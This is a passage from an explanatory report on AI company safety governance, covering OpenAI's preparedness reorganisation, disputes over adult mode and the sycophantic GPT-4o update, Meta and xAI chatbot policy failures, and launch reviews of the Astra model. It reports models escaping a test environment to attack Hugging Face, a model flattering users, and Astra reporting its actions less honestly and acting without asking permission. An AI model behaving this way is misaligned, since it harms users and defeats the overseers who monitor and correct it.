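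Eight months later OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness again. The job included building threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to harm), running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to take the job.

Heidecke's departure in July may not have resulted from the reorganisation. Zeff reported that it came afterwards, but gave no reason for it. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) included the head of safety in a much wider group of executives who left that summer, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. One source told Axios that the departures were seen as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Agarwal also left in July, but her one-year term as chair of the SAG should have ended before then, so her exit may not have left the group without a leader.

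### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

Engadget noted in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness after Heidecke's exit. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its responsibilities among senior staff in existing teams. Several outlets repeated the story, including the Israeli business site CTech in *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

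OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) includes a correction and an apology, and lists Scandinaro's departure as head of preparedness as the only change to the team. The technology site TNW added the denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but kept the original text. TNW pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that nobody disputed that each risk had been assigned to a senior member of staff.

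The two accounts differ less than their headlines do. In both, separate people lead the work on separate risks, and Scandinaro is no longer in charge of it all. He stayed at the company to study the implications of AI that improves itself. The remaining dispute is whether the specialists still form a team. Outsiders can't settle that, and it may matter less than the loss of a full-time head. A full-time head could compare a cyber result with a biological one and notice if the company was applying a looser standard to one of them. Jain can do the same, but she also has to run the rest of safety.

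The timing drew suspicion. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models under evaluation had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Altman had also told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and Engadget linked the restructuring to the planned share sale. CTech relayed a Financial Times report in which an unnamed source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff about the company's focus. None of this shows that OpenAI changed the team's leadership to weaken it, and TNW acknowledged that the sequence of events did not prove a connection. OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams in 2025, before any such incident.

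### Central or embedded?

Chen justified the July change by telling staff in the memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so safety was harder to coordinate than ever. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In August, Brockman made a similar case for tying research, safety, security and model development more closely together.

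The argument has some force, because a safety team that first sees a model when it is nearly finished can ask for another filter or a delay, but probably not for a different way of training. A separate team can also be short of resources. Superalignment had two prominent leaders and a public pledge of computing power, but it apparently got at most a tenth of that power. TNW also raised the danger that a central team becomes the place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". OpenAI's dedicated Preparedness team did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. TNW reported that the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it, and OpenAI had both the team and a head of preparedness for at least part of that time.

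Embedding has a different weakness. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reported critics' view that a safety team inside research is less independent than a separate one and less able to delay a launch. Glaese is now responsible for both research and the staff who may conclude that a model isn't safe enough to use. When those responsibilities conflict, she can make the decision herself without anyone above her learning of the disagreement. She may decide in favour of safety, but the decision depends on her judgement and on what Chen and Altman reward her for.

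Preparedness both assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, though much of the argument treats safety work as a single job. People designing safeguards work better beside the engineers who train the model, while those judging whether the safeguards are good enough need some distance from those engineers. The 2025 standards profile for general-purpose AI suggests managing development separately from testing for the same reason. A company could embed the designers with the engineers and have the assessors report elsewhere. From what OpenAI has disclosed, its specialists in both jobs answer to Jain and then to Glaese, so the distance has to come from the SAG and the board's safety committee. How much they can provide depends heavily on whether the specialists' reports reach them without being toned down.

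The new structure has had one early test. In August 2026, within weeks of the reorganisation, OpenAI disclosed that it had slowed work on Astra, the model that showed signs of critical cyber capability. TNW took this as a sign that something inside the company could still stop a model, and it is evidence against the claim that embedding had left safety staff powerless. But it is a single case, and so soon after the change, most of the people and procedures would still have been the old ones. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. The company has not publicly named the leads for each risk either, so outsiders can't tell who would have to raise the alarm next time, or whether that person's bonus depends on the model's release.

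## When policy staff and product leaders disagree

Reporting lines determine who can settle an argument between a policy team and product leaders, but not who tends to win. The best evidence on who wins comes from individual disputes, and outsiders know the details of only a few. Of the five decisions below, OpenAI made three, Meta one and xAI one. In each case it helps to ask what the rule was, who objected, who decided and what later changed the outcome.

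### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's ban on adult content followed an argument among its staff. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) described the argument after the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users had fallen in love with their companions. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the company's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it was risky to supply Replika. Others argued that adults should be allowed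 to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content.

By 2025 OpenAI had its own chatbot and a strong commercial interest in bringing people back to it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was still sceptical of sexual products that August, when he told an interviewer he was proud that the company had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. He said such things could increase growth or revenue but would conflict with the company's long-term goal. "But sometimes we do get tempted," he added (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5, a model that flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT,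 declared a "Code Orange". He told all employees that the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes his explanation that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this made it less useful or enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that he had not warned employees and that the post caused frustration inside the company. It also reported that Altman had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

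Altman defended the plan by appealing to adult freedom, as some of his staff had defended Replika five years earlier. He compared the age limit to the one on R-rated films and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". This is a serious argument, since sexual fiction is legal and widely read, and a company with hundreds of millions of users should be careful about imposing its taste on them. Critics mainly doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and feared that adults would become dependent on a chatbot that was both a confidant and a sexual partner, objections that didn't depend on disapproval of erotica. The businessman Mark Cuban raised the problem of children's access within a day of the announcement, and added that nobody yet knew how addictive such models could be.

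### The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

A few hours before Altman's post, OpenAI had introduced the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside advisers well qualified to judge both problems. Its eight members had backgrounds in psychology, psychiatry, child development and the study of how people use computers. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names them all, including David Bickham, who studies how social media affects young people's mental health, and Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford.

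The council could advise OpenAI but had no power to stop a product. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on sensitive situations, and stated, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Before the council formally existed, OpenAI had consulted some of its members on which parental controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager might be in distress, and their feedback changed the tone of the messages. OpenAI had already decided to build those controls and wanted help doing it well, whereas with adult mode, the council had to say whether the company should build the product at all.

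OpenAI said in the autumn of 2025 that it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' well-being. By then Altman had publicly announced a launch month. OpenAI had already told the council's members that it intended to go ahead when they unanimously opposed the plan at a briefing in January 2026. They argued that erotica could make users unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways around the age check. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

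The members' agreement carries some weight, because specialists in such different fields could easily have disagreed about how far to restrict adults. But their view was still a forecast, since the product did not yet exist. OpenAI could reasonably have disagreed with the council and published its reasons. It could also have waited for the council's advice before deciding, which would have done little harm in October because the age-prediction system was unfinished anyway.

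At least one council member has since left to join OpenAI. Sara Johansen, a Stanford psychiatrist and one of the original eight members, had become the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy by August 2026, when she spoke for it in OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). She can probably influence product design more from inside than she could at occasional meetings, but she now has a manager and a salary at the company she used to advise. A later version of OpenAI's page on the council lists six members and omits both Johansen and Przybylski.

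### The objections and dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led OpenAI's product policy team, told colleagues that she opposed ChatGPT's adult mode. She also believed that OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation content were too weak and that the company could not do enough to keep adult content away from teenagers. Landymore reported this in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's account.

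OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company alleged that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She replied that the allegation "is absolutely false". In a statement that Landymore quoted, OpenAI denied that her departure was linked to the concerns she had raised at the company. No public evidence settles whether the allegation is true, and her objection to adult mode does not establish why OpenAI dismissed her. She is now a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, according to Slush's conference biography, *Ryan Beiermeister*.

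It is also unclear from the reports whether Beiermeister put her objections in writing, which executive heard them, and whether anyone had to answer them before the project could continue. This makes her team's authority hard to judge. If, as head of product policy, she could only tell colleagues that she disagreed, her team had little formal power over one of the largest changes to its own rules. But the process may have worked as OpenAI intended if she had a formal say and was overruled.

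### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers struggled to make them produce it reliably for the planned feature. Models trained on data that included sexual material also generated scenes of bestiality and incest that were difficult to filter out. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relayed these details from the Financial Times. Staff raised other worries, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the displacement of real relationships. The age check at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI narrowed the plan to text, leaving out erotic images, voice and video, but this would not have resolved most of these objections.

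OpenAI missed its December date and postponed the launch again in early March 2026. A spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* noted that the company still intended to release the feature. Later that month, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that employees had questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission and that investors had weighed its commercial value against the damage to the company's reputation. People inside OpenAI had also discussed scrapping the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult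 Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. In September the feature still had no launch date and the old restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

It is hard to say which objection decided the matter. The Next Web thought it may have been the investors'. Two people had told the Financial Times that some investors saw a "relatively small upside". OpenAI also had other reasons to retreat. It was trying to concentrate on its main products, and closed its Sora video app the same week as part of that effort. It also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just told investors they were among the largest risks to its business.

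The internal and advisory objections did not stop the work at first. OpenAI knew in January that its council unanimously opposed the feature but kept working on it. The objections may still have mattered later, since OpenAI's stated reason for stopping in March, uncertainty about emotional attachment, closely resembles the council's warning. The technical failures probably contributed to the decision too, because an executive can disregard an adviser's opinion about dependence more easily than a test in which the model produces incest content.

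### The GPT-4o update

The dispute over an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, was much shorter. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with whatever they believe. In April 2025, engineers narrowed many candidate versions of the model to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

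OpenAI's Model Behavior team, responsible for the chatbot's tone, also tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the New York Times that colleagues said it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, finishing the rollout on 25 April. Neither the newspaper nor the company has said who made the final decision, although Turley was overseeing the update.

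The two published accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, citing three employees, that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that staff had been discussing the risk for a while but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Some testers had been more concerned about tone and style, and some had said the model felt slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, the decision-makers may have seen good scores and a vague complaint, while the people who could have explained the complaint were discussing it elsewhere.

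OpenAI's deployment process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for faults such as deception mainly to track progress. It later said it had to choose whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The executives' hesitation is understandable, since somebody will dislike the tone of almost any new version.

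However, the favourable results were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Because the A/B test partly measured whether users liked the answers, a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on it. The testers were looking for something the metrics could not measure, and the conflict between their judgement and the results should have been a reason to investigate further.

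Within days, many users complained that the chatbot praised absurd ideas. It told one who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. The complaints led OpenAI to decide by Sunday 27 April to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treated the company's account as evidence that it had released the update prematurely.

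The reversal was only partial. OpenAI restored an update from late March and described it as more balanced, even though Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore continued to use it.

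OpenAI also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. That would give people such as the Model Behavior team a stronger position than they had in April, but they would still need someone senior to agree that their unease justified blocking a launch.

### Meta's rule on romantic conversations with children

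At Meta, public policy staff had approved the rule that failed, as had legal and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist. The rule permitted a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child. It was part of an internal document of more than 200 pages, which Reuters reported on in August 2025, that told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's AI products. The document did set limits, such as a ban on describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had chosen where to draw the line.

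Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman said they were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Several departments had signed off on the text, so the error is hard to explain as one person's slip. Reviewers might have approved a very long document without reading every example closely, or they might have read the examples and considered them tolerable because the standards set a minimum for chatbot behaviour, not an ideal. Meta has not published the comments or approvals that would show which happened.

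Meta's child-safety staff had warned in early 2024 about romantic AI companions, including characters presented as under 18, according to internal messages that New Mexico obtained in a lawsuit against the company. Reuters reported on the messages in January 2026. The state alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected the staff's proposals for stricter limits. Meta replied that New Mexico was selecting documents misleadingly, and that the documents showed Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit companions away from younger users. The messages make it harder to treat "policy staff" as a single party, because one group of specialists can object to a product while another approves the rule that allows it.

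Meta's case also shows a limit to what a policy team's authority can achieve. The approvers apparently had a formal place in the decision, which OpenAI's testers lacked, and they used it to approve the rule. Journalists, and then senators who demanded an explanation, raised the objection that the company's own review had not.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees discussed what to do, and that some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

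The dispute was about how to apply an existing rule. OpenAI reported users to the police when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it concluded that this account did not meet that threshold. The dispute did not involve a launch date or new feature, and there is no sign that revenue influenced the decision. The leaders had to weigh a possible attack against the harm of sending police to the home of someone who might only be writing fiction. OpenAI argued that reporting people too readily can distress them and their families and intrude on their privacy.

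That decision looks much easier in hindsight than it was. To judge the threshold, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had reviewed, how many it had reported, and how many of the account owners went on to hurt anyone. If employees had argued over a thousand such accounts and only one owner had gone on to carry out an attack, a rule that sent every case to the police would have produced 999 unnecessary visits. Given the deaths, it might still have been the better rule. Choosing an age-prediction threshold involves the same kind of trade-off, but here the more serious mistake does far more harm and the probabilities are much harder to estimate.

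OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Canadian ministers then summoned its representatives and demanded changes, and the company made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible. It told the government that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. The employees who had wanted to call the police in June 2025 had therefore argued for roughly the policy that the company adopted eight months later. It isn't publicly known whether they could have appealed to anyone above the leaders who turned them down.

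### Grok's image editing

xAI's rules already prohibited the sexualisation of children and pornographic depictions of real people when users began to make such images with its chatbot, Grok, in late December 2025. Grok could edit photographs posted on X, the social network under the same ownership, and people asked it to undress women or put them in revealing clothes. Some of the pictures showed children. The images drew global condemnation, as *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* recalled.

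Less is known about any argument inside xAI than about those in the other four cases. CNN reported in January 2026 that Elon Musk, who controls the company, had long been unhappy about what he saw as excessive restrictions on Grok, and that he had complained to staff about limits on its image generator shortly before the scandal. Three members of xAI's small safety team announced their departures around the same time. They did not publicly connect their decisions to image editing, so the departures are weak evidence that anyone had objected to the feature. Musk's public position was that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. That policy does little for the person in the photograph, because it punishes the user after the image has been made.

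xAI's first response was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make the pictures but did not forbid them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. In mid-January X said that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. The company could evidently impose such a restriction within weeks of the scandal. It has not explained why it released the feature without one.

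### Comparing the five decisions

| Decision | Rule | Who objected | Who decided | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's adult mode | Ban on adult content, which OpenAI planned to relax for adults | Head of product policy, other staff, the expert council, investors | Altman announced it | Unclear: technical failures, investors, lawsuits and a change of priorities all preceded the retreat |
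| GPT-4o update | Model Spec discouraged sycophancy | Members of the Model Behavior team | Unnamed OpenAI leaders | Users' complaints |
| Meta's chatbot standards | Romantic chats with children acceptable | Nobody known to have objected to the passage itself | Legal, policy and engineering staff approved it | Questions from Reuters |
| Tumbler Ridge account | Report only credible and imminent threats | Some of the staff who reviewed the account | OpenAI leaders | The attack, then the Canadian government |
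| Grok's image editing | Ban on sexualised images of children and pornographic images of real people | No known objection to the feature | Unclear; Musk controls the company | Public anger and regulators |

The GPT-4o update and the first months of adult mode fit the familiar story of careful policy staff warning and ambitious product leaders overruling them. Meta's standards don't fit it, because policy staff helped approve them. The Tumbler Ridge decision fits poorly, because the leaders were applying a safety rule and had no product to launch. Too little is known about xAI to say whether there was a dispute.

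Giving policy staff a veto would therefore have had a different effect in each case. It could have stopped HH, if the testers had been confident enough to use it. It might have ended adult mode in the autumn of 2025 and saved OpenAI several months of work. At Meta it would not have changed the written standards unless someone on the policy staff had objected to them. A second reader who had not helped draft them would have been more useful there, especially one who read the examples and asked what each would look like in a conversation with a real child.

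In at least two of the cases, outside pressure succeeded where internal objections had failed. Users forced OpenAI to withdraw HH after testers had failed to stop it, and the Canadian government obtained a referral rule closer to what some employees had wanted. Adult mode is a less certain example, since the investors were outsiders but the engineers' problems were internal. The speed of the response also varied widely. Anyone who opened ChatGPT could see that HH was flattering them, and OpenAI had an older version ready, so the correction took about three days. Meta's standards remained in force until a journalist obtained a copy, because a parent who saw one disturbing conversation could not have known that the company's rules allowed it.

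The drawback of relying on outsiders is that users, reporters and governments mostly respond to harm that has already happened or to leaked documents. Adult mode is the only one of the five cases in which the company stopped before the public had the product, and Altman had made that possible by announcing it early. If OpenAI had released the feature without announcing it first, critics and most investors would have had no chance to object beforehand.

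### Disputes that stay inside the company

These five cases are a poor sample of how such disagreements usually end. When policy staff persuade a product team to drop a feature, journalists have no event to report. The employees who won have no reason to leak the argument, and the company may not want to reveal that it considered the feature. Staff who lose are more likely to talk, and a harmful product gives reporters a reason to look for them.

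An example with invented figures shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose policy staff win 80 of 100 disputes, and the public hears about 2 of the wins and 8 of the 20 losses. Policy staff would appear to lose 80% of the time when they actually lose 20%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures, so the published cases can show how a check failed but not how often checks fail.

The dispute over Replika is a rare public example of the other kind of outcome. Krueger and her colleagues wanted OpenAI to stop supplying the companion app, the two companies stopped working together, and OpenAI's usage policy became stricter. The new rule was public in 2021, but the detailed account of the argument behind it appeared in the New York Times four years later, and only because the newspaper was investigating what had since gone wrong with ChatGPT.

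Companies sometimes publicise a decision to cancel a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission before acting. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that drew partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. After the GPT-4o update, the company had promised to let deception block a launch, and the cancellation appears to keep that promise. It is less clear that the decision settled a disagreement, because the report does not describe any product leader who wanted to release the model regardless. Companies also benefit from publicising such decisions and can choose which cancelled releases to discuss.

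The bias doesn't always make companies look worse, because some objections are too tentative to become disputes that anyone could report. In 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study led to the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it. Some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. Their doubts were reasonable, since lonely or distressed people may simply use a chatbot more, but a reminder to take a break would have been an easy precaution. The idea went no further for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

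As far as is known, no executive overruled the researchers, so the episode might not appear in a company's record of formal disputes. A fair count of disagreements should include proposals that staff dropped because they expected to lose, as well as those they quietly won. Companies could supply part of this count by recording each serious objection to a launch, the response and the result, and letting an auditor read the file. That record would still leave out suggestions that researchers never made because they didn't think them worth the trouble.

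## Launch review and the decision to release

A launch review is a formal process in which staff put the safety evidence in writing, reviewers judge it, and an executive decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI has published its rules for this process and applied them in August and September 2026 to Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyberattack.

### From test results to a release decision

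OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals only with catastrophes. The April 2025 version covers only three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). It counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This threshold is far higher than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

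OpenAI's review process covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as agents that only its own staff will use if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. An existing model needs a new review if its conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer apply, for example because customers can now fine-tune it. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies.

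The review starts with a Capabilities Report. Staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the High or Critical threshold. They are supposed to use the best available tools and test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would find ways around refusals. The SAG reads the results and can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.

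If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one to safeguards, present evidence of how well those safeguards work and estimate the remaining risk. They have to consider both a malicious user and a model that acts harmfully on its own. They can argue, for example, that the model will refuse a malicious user's requests, that monitoring will catch the user in time, or that only trusted people will have access.

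OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable advice, but it also encourages the SAG to look for a way to launch.

OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the SAG's recommendation or decide without the group's participation. OpenAI said the SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster", so its members cannot stop a launch by withholding their advice.

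OpenAI's leadership can launch or withdraw a model without the SAG, and the framework does not require it to announce that it has done so. There are reasons for this rule. A small committee should not be able to block a decision by failing to agree, and in an emergency executives may need to withdraw a model before the committee can meet. However, OpenAI already has a fast track for urgent risks, and leadership's power to act without the SAG is not limited to emergencies.

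The SAG also depends on the leaders it advises, who appoint its members and chair. The chair makes any final decisions for the group. A chief executive who found the SAG too cautious could openly reject its advice, or wait until the one-year terms ended and appoint someone else.

After leadership decides, the board may reverse the decision or require a different course, and its safety committee can demand information. Employees have less power, but they can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. A researcher who had reported an alarming result could therefore find out whether it reached the decision-makers.

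### Is the April 2025 text still in force?

OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the April 2025 text as of early December 2026, although it has said it will. In August, the company told reporters it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wanted before large training runs. Its November account of protections from research to release described current practice but did not announce a new version of the framework.

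When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The April 2025 version had itself loosened an earlier promise. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards. This change was smaller than it sounds, because the earlier limit already applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. A more significant addition allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It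 must also remain more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply lowering its standards to match the least protective rival, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI used to share some of its release reviews with Microsoft, its largest investor, through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint panel that was supposed to review models before release. The DSB came up in the spring of 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in connection with two episodes that press accounts have tended to confuse. One involved a test Microsoft ran in India, and the other involved something Sam Altman told a colleague.

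In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used GPT-4, before the DSB had reviewed the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, raised the test again at the trial. According to TechCrunch, she did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to have a process that people reliably followed before models became more powerful.

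Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a different model did not need to go to the DSB. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026) did not mention the DSB but reported her wider complaint that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Murati has since co-founded her own AI company, so she is not a disinterested witness. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to justify removing him, so her evidence is harder to dismiss as a grudge.

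Musk's lawyers made a broader allegation. Piedmont Exedra reported that they asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying as an expert on nonprofit governance, replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is evidence of how serious the conduct would be, but not that it happened. Murati's testimony about what Altman told her also does not establish that the model was released without a review.

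Neither trial report includes a reply from OpenAI about the DSB. TechCrunch reported that the company's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. Her answer may have damaged Musk's case, but it does not explain either episode.

The two episodes call for different remedies. A company whose partner can deploy its models needs a contract or a technical control that stops the partner from deploying them too early. If an executive says that a model is exempt from review, staff need a written exemption from whoever has the authority to grant it. The Preparedness Framework partly provides this, since the SAG decides whether an unclear case needs a review. However, leadership can still act without the SAG.

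### Astra

Astra was the first test of how OpenAI would act at its highest risk level, Critical. A model is Critical for cyberattack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

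| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July security incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed that its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
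| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause as a response to the July attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The measures OpenAI took on 7 August were more clearly a result of the framework. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It then restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

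Once the monitoring system flagged worrying activity, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Before July, the company had monitored the uses it considered riskiest, but not every training run or evaluation in which a model could use tools.

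#### The evidence for a Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the result because Astra might have learned about some of the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. So OpenAI built another test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

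OpenAI's security experts then asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas or directing its research. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found a way to gain greater control of the operating system within 12 hours.

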